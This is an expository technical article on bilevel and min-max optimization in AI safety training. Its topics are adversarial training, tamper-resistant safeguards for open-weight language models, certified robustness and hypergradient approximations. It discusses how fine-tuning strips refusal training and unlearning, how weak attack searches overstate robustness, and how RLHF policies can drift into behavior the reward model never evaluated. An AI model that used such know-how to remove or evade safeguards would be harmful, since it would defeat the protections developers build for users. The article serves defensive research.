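# Min-max and bilevel optimization in AI safety training, and where the guarantees fail

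## Two-level problems and who moves first

In a bilevel optimization problem, one party chooses first, a second party sees that choice and picks its own best reply, and the first party's result depends on that reply. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (Pujara and Sinha, 2025) describes a government that pays farmers to keep their fertilizer use within a certain range. The farmers then decide how much to use based on profit, and their decisions determine the amount of pollution. Several methods for training AI systems to behave safely have the same structure, in which the developer moves first.

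A company may train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and then put it online for anyone to download. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model for download on 1 December, saying that customers can run it on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. Some people customize models by removing their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the hosting platform had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the guardrails. Because these are only labels, the figure is better evidence of how common the practice is than of how well it works.

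The company has to choose a model now that will still be safe after a stranger has modified it. The stranger takes the model as given and changes it to suit some purpose, so the company cannot state its problem properly without some account of what the stranger will do.

### Some training vocabulary

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the (usually billions of) numbers that training adjusts. The letter θ stands for all of them together. A loss is a single number that scores how badly a model does on some data. For text the usual one is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little the opposite way:

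$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is more of the same on a finished model, usually with a much smaller dataset that somebody has picked for a purpose. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is a cheap version. It leaves each big table of weights alone and trains two thin tables whose product it adds on top. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.

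Developers build safeguards with the same tools. Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge, so that the model does badly on a "forget set" of hazardous material and as well as before on everything else. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) addresses both, because a few steps of fine-tuning could undo the standard versions of either. Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations to remove a safeguard. A model has open weights when the public can download its parameters, whether or not its training data and code are also public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses the term in this narrow sense.

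A reward model is a separate network that scores answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers that score highly.

### Bilevel and min-max problems

Let x be what the developer controls and y what the other party controls. A bilevel problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} F(x, y^*(x)) \quad \text{where} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_{y \in Y} g(x, y).$$

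The minimization over x is the outer problem, and F is the outer loss. The minimization over y is the inner problem. "Arg min" means the choices of y that make g as small as possible, so y*(x) is the other party's best reply to x. Textbooks also use the terms upper and lower level, or leader and follower. "Leader" and "follower" come from Stackelberg games, and *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) traces bilevel optimization back to those games.

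When the developer changes x, the outer loss changes both directly and through the follower's reply. The second effect makes nested problems awkward. Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues give an example in which the outer loss is θ² − θφ − φ² and the follower chooses φ to minimize the negative of that loss. Each party's problem is convex in its own variable, and so easy to solve on its own. But a constraint forces the follower to choose φ = θ, and substituting that reply turns the outer loss into −θ², which is concave.

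The definition doesn't require the follower to oppose the leader. The farmers want a profit and are indifferent to the river. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model to sort its invoices has an objective g that doesn't include safety, but the fine-tuning may still damage the model's safeguards.

If the follower *is* an enemy in the strict sense, wanting exactly what the developer does not want, then g = −F. Minimizing −F is the same as maximizing F, so the best reply is whatever makes the developer's loss largest. With f for the one loss that both parties now care about, the bilevel problem collapses to

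$$\min_{x \in X} \max_{y \in Y} f(x, y).$$

This is a min-max problem, and it is a special case of the bilevel one.

The version that machine learning took up comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trained image classifiers against inputs that an attacker had altered very slightly. Writing u for an image and v for its correct label, their problem is

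$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, u + \delta, v) \Big].$$

For each image, the inner problem searches for the alteration δ that raises the loss most, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to reduce the average (𝔼) of those worst losses over images. The threat set S contains the alterations the search may consider, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than some small amount ε. It corresponds to Y in the general formulas above. Someone has to define S before training starts, and even a perfect solution accounts only for the alterations in S.

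*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the same image problem with a separate loss for the attacker. If that loss is the negative of the training loss, the problem is still min-max. Otherwise, the attacker's goal differs slightly from maximizing the training loss, and the problem is only bilevel.

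### Why the order matters

Both formulas put the developer first. A toy example shows how much hangs on that. Let the loss be

$$f(x, y) = (x - y)^2,$$

with x and y both between −1 and 1. The developer picks x and wants the loss small. The attacker picks y and wants it large.

Suppose the developer goes first. The attacker sees x and picks whichever end of the interval is farther away, at a distance of 1 + |x|, so the loss is (1 + |x|)². The developer's best choice is therefore the middle, x = 0, where the loss is 1. At x = 0.5 the loss is 2.25, and at x = 1 it is 4.

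Now let the attacker go first. Wherever y is, the developer sets x = y and the loss is 0.

So min-max gives 1 and max-min gives 0, for the same function and the same two players. Going second never hurts in a game like this. A classical theorem shows when it doesn't help either, but the theorem requires the loss to be bowl-shaped (convex) in x and dome-shaped (concave) in y. The function (x − y)² fails the second requirement because, for a fixed x, it is a bowl in y. Neural network losses generally fail both. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue from this that researchers had been using the wrong notion of a solution. Much earlier work looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone. That notion belongs to games in which both players move at once, whereas in adversarial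 training one player picks a classifier and the other then attacks it.

The toy game has no such equilibrium, because the developer always wants to close the distance between x and y, and once the two coincide, the attacker wants to move to an endpoint.

Developers get the order of moves wrong when they take the natural approach of collecting the attacks already in circulation and training a model until they stop working. In the toy game, suppose all the known attacks are at y = 1. The developer moves to x = 1 and measures a loss of 0. After release, somebody tries y = −1, and the loss is 4, the largest value the function can take. The measurement was correct for the max-min problem, where the developer moves second, but after release the attacker moves second, which is the min-max problem.

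Who sees the other's move matters more than who moves first. If the attacker commits first but chooses between −1 and 1 by a secret coin toss, the developer's expected loss is x² + 1, which is never below 1, so the developer loses the advantage of moving second. A developer who releases weights cannot hide its move in the same way. It could toss a coin to decide which model to publish, but anyone who downloads the weights can see which model was chosen.

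A developer who releases a model's weights therefore moves first. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious fine-tuning from this starting point. In its setup, the defender acts once, and the attacker then looks at the weights and decides, among other things, how long to train. The developer can train for longer too, but has to fix that amount before the attacker picks a larger one. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet is better off, since it can add filters, retrain the model or close an account after an attack appears. But the company still moves first with each version it puts online, because the prompts arrive later.

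Developers can partly control the order in which defenders and attackers move. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the release date as the leader's choice. A lab can give defenders a new model some number of rounds before the public gets it, with a penalty for each round of delay, and it picks the policy that does best once defenders and attackers have both responded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that attackers may find a substitute model elsewhere while they wait. A head start helps defenders protect their own systems, but it doesn't strengthen the safeguards inside the model, which still face an attacker who has seen the weights.

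### When the reply is not unique

The bilevel formula doesn't specify which reply the follower picks when several are equally good for the follower, though those replies may differ greatly for the developer. This choice can change the solution to a bilevel problem, but it makes no difference in a min-max problem, because all the tied replies give the same f.

A small change to the toy game shows this. The developer's loss is still (x − y)², but the follower now cares only about making y² large, so y = −1 and y = 1 are both best replies to any x. A developer who assumes that ties break in its favor plays x = 1, expecting y = 1 and a loss of 0. If the follower chooses −1 instead, the loss is 4. A developer who assumes the worst plays x = 0 and has a loss of 1 either way. Pujara and Sinha call these the optimistic and pessimistic positions.

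Such ties can arise in ordinary fine-tuning. The firm with the invoices might arrive at either of two models that sort them equally well, only one of which still refuses dangerous requests. The firm has no reason to prefer one to the other and may never find out which it got. Safety seems to call for the pessimistic position, but the optimistic one is easier to handle mathematically because under suitable conditions it reduces to an ordinary one-level problem. The pessimistic one, as Pujara and Sinha point out, has three levels, since someone must also search among the tied replies for the worst. A training method that simulates a fine-tuning run takes neither position and uses whichever reply the simulated run happens to reach.

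### What the inner problem varies

Safety training methods with this structure fall into four families, according to what the inner problem is free to change.

| The inner problem varies | What the inner side optimizes | What limits it | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Raises the loss on safe behavior by changing the input | The inputs or edits the search may try | Min-max, or bilevel if the attack has its own loss |
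| Activations | Raises the loss on safe behavior by shifting the model's internal state | The size of the shift and the layers it may touch | Min-max, often with an added term for general ability |
| Weights | Lowers a fine-tuning loss of its own | The data and the number of steps in the simulated run | Bilevel |
| A policy | Raises the score from a learned reward model | Often a penalty for straying from a starting model | Bilevel |

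The row on prompts is the text version of the image problem, with the attacker changing words instead of pixels. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes, and a change to them is called a latent perturbation. A defense called Vaccine trains a model on refusals while perturbing its activations. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the aim is for refusals to survive harmful fine-tuning. The perturbation stands in for the effect of fine-tuning on the model's internals, not mainly for an attacker who edits activations directly. Experiments are needed to test whether it is a good stand-in, because the formula doesn't show this.

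When the attacker changes the model's weights, as in the case this section began with, the follower could in principle also be a direct opponent. Some defenses search for the most damaging small shift in the weights, which is a min-max problem. Simulating a fine-tuning run is different because the simulated attacker lowers its own training loss, and Tamirisa and colleagues deliberately gave the developer an outer loss that is not the negative of it. They also averaged the outer loss over a collection of simulated attacks. The average can be low while one attack still succeeds, so a low outer loss is weaker evidence of robustness here than in a true min-max problem.

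In the last family, the follower is the policy that the developer is training. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) formulates learning from human feedback with the reward model in the outer problem and the policy in the inner one. The outer loss measures how badly the reward model predicts which of two pieces of behavior a person will prefer. The inner problem trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score. The problems are nested because the policy produces the behavior that people compare, so changing the reward model changes the policy and therefore the data on which the reward model has to be accurate. There is no attacker, and the policy's objective contains no term for fooling the reward model, but raising the score can still lead to behavior that the reward model has not evaluated before.

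## What a solved inner problem would guarantee

Retraining a model on attacks that have already worked can patch known weaknesses. Mądry and colleagues intended their min-max formulation to cover attacks that nobody has tried as well. They argued that if the loss stays small even after the inner maximization, it is small for every alteration in the threat set, so no allowed attack will fool the network. In their 2017 abstract, they described a guarantee that would protect "against any adversary", but in the 2018 conference version they changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The narrower wording is accurate, though even the narrower guarantee depends on several premises.

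### The argument and its premises

Suppose someone attacks a trained model with an alteration δ. Let H(δ) be the harm that results, L(δ) the developer's loss on the altered input, and S the threat set. The developer would like to conclude that the harm is at most some small number B:

$$H(\delta) \;\le\; L(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\delta' \in S} L(\delta') \;\le\; B.$$

The conclusion needs four premises.

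1. The threat set contains the real attack, so δ is in S.
2. The developer has found the inner maximum, or has at least bounded it from above by B.
3. The loss measures the harm, so H(δ) is never larger than L(δ).
4. What holds on the developer's own examples also holds on unseen data.

When an image classifier gets an image wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over all images, then at most about one image in ten can have a successful attack in S, because a larger share would be enough to push the average above 0.07.

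The guarantee holds for any model with a small worst-case loss, whether or not the developer solved the outer problem to get it. But a perfect solution to the min-max problem can still have a large loss, and then it guarantees very little. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label.

The chain assumes that the inner problem maximizes the developer's own loss. A simulated fine-tuning run doesn't do this, so the developer must also assume that the real fine-tuner will do no more damage than the simulated one.

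### A classifier small enough to solve exactly

A classifier with weights w = (3, −1) takes two numbers, computes the score 3x₁ − x₂, and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The input x = (1, 1) has a score of 2, and its correct label is "positive", so the classifier is right with a margin of 2.

Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to ε. Lowering the first coordinate by ε costs 3ε of margin and raising the second by ε costs another ε. The two coordinates contribute separately, so no other move in this box does more damage, and the worst margin is

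$$2 - 3\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 2 - 4\varepsilon.$$

The worst margin falls from 0.4 at ε = 0.4 to −0.4 at ε = 0.6. It crosses zero at ε = 0.5, where the classifier goes from safe to broken.

The developer therefore has a proof for ε = 0.4. But if the real attacker can make any change with a Euclidean (straight-line) length of 0.7, the most damaging change points directly against w. Since w has length √10 ≈ 3.16, the margin falls to 2 − 0.7 × 3.16 ≈ −0.21. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this attack, which moves the first coordinate by about 0.66, well outside the box that defines the threat set.

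The same classifier can fail in two other ways. The first is an *unsolved inner problem*. If ε = 0.6 and the developer's search changes only the second coordinate, the lowest margin it finds is 1.4, although the box contains a point with a margin of −0.4. The second is a *wrong loss*. If ε = 0.4 and the point (0.6, 1.4), a corner of the box, is actually a negative example, the classifier still gives it a score of 0.4 and labels it positive, as the training objective requires.

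A better search or a proof can deal with an unsolved inner problem, but neither helps against an attack outside the set of attacks considered. If the loss is wrong, working harder on the inner problem may make matters worse, because training then enforces the wrong answer more thoroughly.

### Why a search is not a certificate

The loss from any attack that a search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the argument requires an upper bound. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with ordinary testing. An average over test images may be too high or too low by chance, but a measurement based on a search for attacks can err only toward making the model look safer than it is.

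They then attacked several published image defenses with stronger searches, some of which used no gradients. One defense, which cleaned up images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy under its original test attack to 0% under the new search. Another, which added randomness, fell from 36% to below 1%. These defenses had mostly made attacks hard to find using gradients, but the attacks still existed, a problem called gradient masking. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, stayed close to 47% accuracy under attack.

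Mądry and colleagues have good evidence for their method, but it comes from searching for attacks. In their own tests, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They acknowledged that this could not rule out an isolated, much worse attack.

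A certificate bounds the worst case from above. In the toy classifier, there are two coordinates and each weight has absolute value at most 3, so the margin can fall by at most 2 × 3 × ε = 6ε. This bound is crude but always valid. An error requires the margin to fall by at least 2, so no perturbation can cause one when ε is below 1/3.

| ε | Fall found by the one-coordinate search | True largest fall (4ε) | Crude upper bound (6ε) | Result |
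|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Safe, and the crude bound proves it |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Safe, but the crude bound can't prove it |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Broken, and the search misses it |

For a neural network, the true column is usually impractical to compute. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes, so developers work with the columns on either side. One common upper bound tracks, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each number inside the network could take. It treats the numbers as if they could all reach their extremes at once, so the ranges widen with depth and include outputs that no real input produces.

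The gap between the two kinds of bound can be large. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It classified 42.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. But a verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, and the researchers put the certified accuracy at about zero. They then trained a second network of the same design to be easy to verify. The gap nearly disappeared, with 36.7% accuracy under attack and 35.8% certified accuracy. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 53.7%, from 73.6% for the first network.

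Another kind of certificate limits how fast the score can change. If moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d, then an input with score f(x) is safe within a radius of |f(x)|/K. The toy classifier has K = √10, which gives a radius of 2/3.16 ≈ 0.63, so a change of length 0.7 could break it. In a deep network, K is the product of the limits of all the layers, which can be so large that the certified radius is tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the network from layers that cannot stretch distances, and scales this design to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss certificates, though LipNeXt's apply only to changes limited by Euclidean length.

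### Leaving the threat set

Even a certificate covers only the alterations in S. In early work on images, Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, where pixels run from 0 to 1. It kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack of that size, but accuracy dropped sharply when the attack's ε went slightly above 0.3. The classifier also resisted some attacks limited by Euclidean length, which it had not been trained on, so robustness can carry over to other kinds of change.

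How well robustness to one attack transfers to another depends on the pair. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types, including compression artifacts and elastic image warping. Robustness to one type often transferred poorly, and training against warping sometimes made a model weaker against other types. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added four new attacks to imitate an opponent who invents an attack after the defense is finished. The defenses it evaluated gave little protection.

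More recent robust models still often disagree with people on images outside the threat set. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which keeps 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently chose different labels, then asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. These pictures fall outside the threat set because they are not small alterations of photographs. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%).

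That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when two models split over two labels, a person's choice must match exactly one of them, so the average over the four classifiers has to be 50%. The better test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people's labels matched one another's 81.3% of the time. The pictures were still chosen to be hard for robust models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point gap.

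### When the loss is wrong

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest example. It examines a digit classifier with a proof that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move it off the correct label. The researchers altered digits from those images by hand, within that limit, until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the handmade images and on 60% of images from an automated version of the attack.

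Every one of those images was in the threat set, and the certificate did solve the inner problem. The failure came from the loss, which still used the old label for a picture that now showed something else. Shrinking ε enough to exclude these images would also remove protection against meaningless changes of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches human judgment is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, so no easy choice of S avoids the problem.

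The attacker's loss can be wrong as well. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker wants mistakes, while the inner problem usually maximizes cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten labels, and one alteration leaves the model with 11% on the correct label and no more than 10% on any other. The model still answers correctly, even though the loss is about 2.2. Another alteration puts 49% on the correct label and 51% on a wrong one, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only about 0.7. Given these two alterations, a search that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy would pick the first and miss the error caused by the second.

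An error is impossible if the true maximum is below 0.69, as calculated near the start of this section, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that using cross-entropy this way "voids all guarantees". But real networks rarely get the maximum that low on every image, and above that level their objection holds. In their remedy, the attacker tries each wrong label in turn and maximizes its lead over the right one, while the developer still minimizes cross-entropy. The problem is then bilevel because the two objectives differ. On CIFAR-10 the resulting attack matched AutoAttack, but training against it produced about the same robustness as the usual method, so the mismatch in objectives does not explain most of the remaining errors.

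### From training images to new ones

Even with the right set of allowed perturbations, an accurate search and a sensible loss, a result on training images may not hold on other images. The gap between training and test accuracy is much wider under attack than on unaltered images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a CIFAR-10 network that classified all its training images correctly, even under attack, but got only 47% of attacked test images and about 87% of unaltered ones right.

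Longer training can widen the gap. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that, between the best point during training and the end, the error on attacked test images rose by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 22.8 on ImageNet. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls the gap a persistent challenge.

Developers can detect this failure in advance by running the attack on images they kept out of training. The same test can miss problems caused by an attack outside the threat set, an unsolved inner problem or a wrong loss. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives statistical upper and lower bounds on the risk for unseen data, and the gap between them narrows as the training set grows. Such bounds require future inputs to come from the same source as the training data, and an attacker may have no reason to meet that condition.

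### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classification is the easiest case for nested training, since researchers can write the threat set in one line and have worked on the same benchmarks since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust models from the main public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes limited to 8 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% at the same limit, against a weaker attack. The best model still misclassifies about one attacked image in four. The CIFAR-10 entries in the review end in 2024.

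More data alone seems unlikely to close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and found that robustness improves only logarithmically with the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data. It also found that careful selection of the images mattered more than their number.

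Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. In Bunzel's review, they score on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than standard models of the same or a similar design. Models with provable robustness lose even more accuracy. With a limit of 8 per pixel on CIFAR-10, the highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from a network with a specialized architecture that classifies only 54.8% of unaltered images correctly.

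## How the inner problem is approximated

To train a network on a nested problem, developers need a gradient of the outer loss even when nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The outer loss is F(x, y*(x)), and by the chain rule its gradient, the hypergradient, has two parts:

$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x} + \Big(\frac{dy^*}{dx}\Big)^{\top} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

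The first part holds the follower's reply fixed, and standard software computes it easily. The second part accounts for how the reply changes with x. It contains the Jacobian dy*/dx, a table of how each number the leader controls affects each number the follower controls. If each controls the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, the table has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. The methods below estimate the second part without building the table, or avoid needing it.

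### Danskin's theorem

In a min-max problem the second part drops out. If the worst attack y* lies inside the threat set, the loss is flat in y at that point, so a small shift in the reply makes no difference. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, covers maxima on the edge of the set as well. Write M(x) for the worst-case loss, the maximum of f(x, y) over y. If the threat set is closed, bounded and the same for every x, if f has a continuous gradient in x, and if only one y* attains the maximum, then

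$$\nabla M(x) = \nabla_x f(x, y^*).$$

The developer can find the worst attack, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step against it. In the toy game with loss (x − y)², the worst attack against x = 0.5 is y = −1. The gradient with y held fixed is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, which is also the slope of the worst-case loss (1 + |x|)² at x = 0.5.

Each condition matters. In the example from Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, the constraint φ = θ made the set of allowed replies depend on θ. Freezing φ in their outer loss, θ² − θφ − φ², gives a gradient of 2θ − φ, which equals θ under the constraint. The true gradient is −2θ, so a developer who froze the reply would update θ in the wrong direction.

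When several attacks tie, the theorem gives only the slope in each direction, which is the largest slope among the tied attacks. Mądry and colleagues inferred that a step against any one of the tied attacks would still lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproves this with a counterexample. The inference also fails in the toy game at x = 0, where y = −1 and y = 1 tie. Training against y = 1 moves x to the right. If x moves to 0.1, the attack at y = −1 raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.21, and a smaller step still raises it, but by less.

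No step could have helped there, since x = 0 is already the best choice. With more weights, a step against one of the tied attacks can raise the worst-case loss even where improvement is possible. If the worst-case loss is 10|x₁| + x₂ and x₁ = 0, lowering x₂ alone always reduces it. But a step against one of the tied attacks also moves x₁, which adds 100 units of loss for each unit removed by lowering x₂.

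Near-ties seem to be common in practice. In a lecture on his work with Robey and colleagues, Volkan Cevher showed that searches from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that made CIFAR-10 training more stable and raised robustness faster early on. But the ordinary method still performed better for networks with the usual components, and the researchers say that current theory cannot explain why.

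Failing to reach the maximum is a more familiar problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because nobody solves the inner problem exactly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that people usually stop the search early, and that a poor inner solution can give a misleading outer gradient. In the toy game at x = 0.5, a search that starts at y = 0.8 climbs to a local maximum at y = 1. The outer gradient there is −1, so the developer moves x to the right, although the true gradient is 3 and x should move left.

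### Simple alternation

Most adversarial training alternates between running a few attack steps and taking one outer step with the attack's result frozen. This needs almost no more memory than ordinary training, but with a ten-step attack, each outer step takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

In a min-max problem, alternating updates use the gradient given by Danskin's theorem, but evaluate it before the inner search has finished. They can also cycle without converging, even when every gradient is correct. Bilevel problems add another error because the follower optimizes something other than the outer loss. At the follower's optimum, the outer loss generally still changes with the follower's variables, so the outer gradient includes a term for how the follower's response shifts. Alternation omits this term, and optimizing the follower more fully doesn't make it zero.

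When the inner problem is a simulated fine-tuning run, the released weights affect the outer loss only through the run that starts from them. If the developer treats the fine-tuned weights as constants when computing the outer gradient, that gradient is zero and training cannot begin.

### A fine-tuning attacker with one weight

A model with a single weight θ is enough to compare the alternatives. The attacker starts at w₀ = θ and takes K gradient steps of size α on the loss ½aw², where a > 0 is the curvature. The attacker would like to reach w = 0. Each step replaces w with w − αaw, which multiplies it by c = 1 − αa, so the final weight is

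$$w_K = c^K \theta.$$

The developer wants the attacker's loss to stay high, so the outer loss is −½a w_K². Substituting for w_K gives −½a c^(2K) θ², whose gradient is

$$-a\,\theta\,c^{2K}.$$

One factor of c^K comes from the outer loss at the final weight, and the other from the effect of θ on that weight. The developer subtracts this gradient, which pushes θ away from zero, so the attacker has to move the weight farther.

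The attacker and the developer have opposite objectives, but Danskin's theorem still doesn't help. If the attacker ran to convergence, the final weight would be 0 wherever it started, and the developer's choice of θ would make no difference. The choice matters only because the attacker stops early. With αa = 0.05 and K = 64, c^K is about 0.038 and c^(2K) about 0.0014, so the useful gradient is almost zero. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran et al., 2019) describes the same problem in networks, where the result of the inner run depends less on the starting weights the longer it continues.

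### Differentiating through the inner steps

*Unrolling* treats the whole inner run as one long computation and differentiates through it. If each step is w_{k+1} = w_k − α∇g(w_k), its Jacobian is I − αH_k, where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature at step k. The chain rule multiplies them:

$$\nabla_\theta F = (I - \alpha H_0)(I - \alpha H_1)\cdots(I - \alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla F(w_K).$$

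Software works through the product from the right, starting with the last step. It multiplies each Hessian by one vector without forming the full Hessian, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. In the example, every factor is c, and the formula gives the true gradient.

The backward pass takes a lot of memory because it needs the weights from every step. For an 8-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight, one set takes 16 gigabytes and 64 sets take about a terabyte. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compares the alternatives. Saving only every √K-th step and recomputing the others cuts the number of stored sets to the order of √K, but takes about twice the computing time. For 64 steps, about 8 saved sets plus up to 8 for the stretch being recomputed take 256 gigabytes. Computing the derivatives forward during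 the run avoids storing the weights from every step, but it requires the full Jacobian, which is infeasible for a model this size. These figures exclude the activations inside each step, which *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (Chayti and Jaggi, 2024) describes as the primary bottleneck in deep networks.

Unrolling gives the exact gradient for an attacker who takes exactly K steps. When the run stands in for a fully solved inner problem, the gradient has an error that may grow before it shrinks as steps are added. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) bounds this error for runs in which each step shrinks the distance to the solution by a factor ρ. The bound contains the term kρ^(k−1), where k is the number of steps. For ρ = 0.95, this term rises from 1 at the first step to about 7.5 at the twentieth and is still 2.5 at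 the 64th. A few more inner steps can therefore make the gradient worse even as the inner solution improves. This happens when x changes the inner loss itself, as the weights of a reward model do. If x is only the starting point of the inner run, this term is zero.

*Truncation* keeps only the last S steps in the backward pass. Shaban and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially as S grows if the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a similar theorem. In experiments, Shaban and colleagues usually got competitive results with half the computing time and much less memory. Mehmood and colleagues found that leaving out the early steps also reduces the temporary growth in error. Starting each inner run where the last one ended has a similar effect.

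These results are less useful for defending against fine-tuning than for problems in which x influences every inner step, because there the last few steps carry most of x's effect. In fine-tuning, the released weights enter only at step 0, which truncation removes. In the one-weight example, the truncated gradient is exactly zero for every S up to K. The theorem still holds because the true gradient is also exponentially small, but the estimate captures none of it. The developer also can't start each simulated attack where the last one ended, because a real attacker has to start from the released weights.

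### The first-order approximation

The *first-order approximation* replaces the product of Jacobians with the identity matrix. This assumes that fine-tuning adds a constant to the weights, so that moving the starting weights would move the final weights by the same amount. The developer runs the simulated attack, computes the outer gradient at the final weights, and applies it to the starting weights. Memory no longer grows with K, and the method needs no second derivatives.

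The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a few examples give good performance on a new task. The full method unrolls those steps, which requires second derivatives. On the MiniImagenet image benchmark, leaving out the second derivatives barely changed performance and sped up the network computation by about 33%. The paper's partial explanation is that networks built from ReLUs, units that either pass a number through or output zero, are almost linear locally, so their second derivatives may mostly be close to zero.

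In the one-weight example, the first-order estimate is

$$-a\,\theta\,c^{K}, \quad \text{against the true} \quad -a\,\theta\,c^{2K}.$$

The estimate is therefore too large by a factor of 1/c^K. This error is small when αa and K are both small. With αa = 0.01 and K = 5, which is typical of the meta-learning experiments that tested the method, the estimate is 5% too large. With αa = 0.05 and K = 64, it is about 27 times too large.

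An estimate that was 27 times too large in every direction would do little harm on its own, since the developer could take smaller steps. But a network's curvature varies by direction. In another direction, where αa = 0.01, the estimate is only 1.9 times too large after 64 steps, so the combined gradient has the wrong direction as well as the wrong length. The outer loss usually also includes a term for general ability, whose gradient the developer computes exactly. The error then shifts the balance between safety and ability by an amount that depends on the length of the attack.

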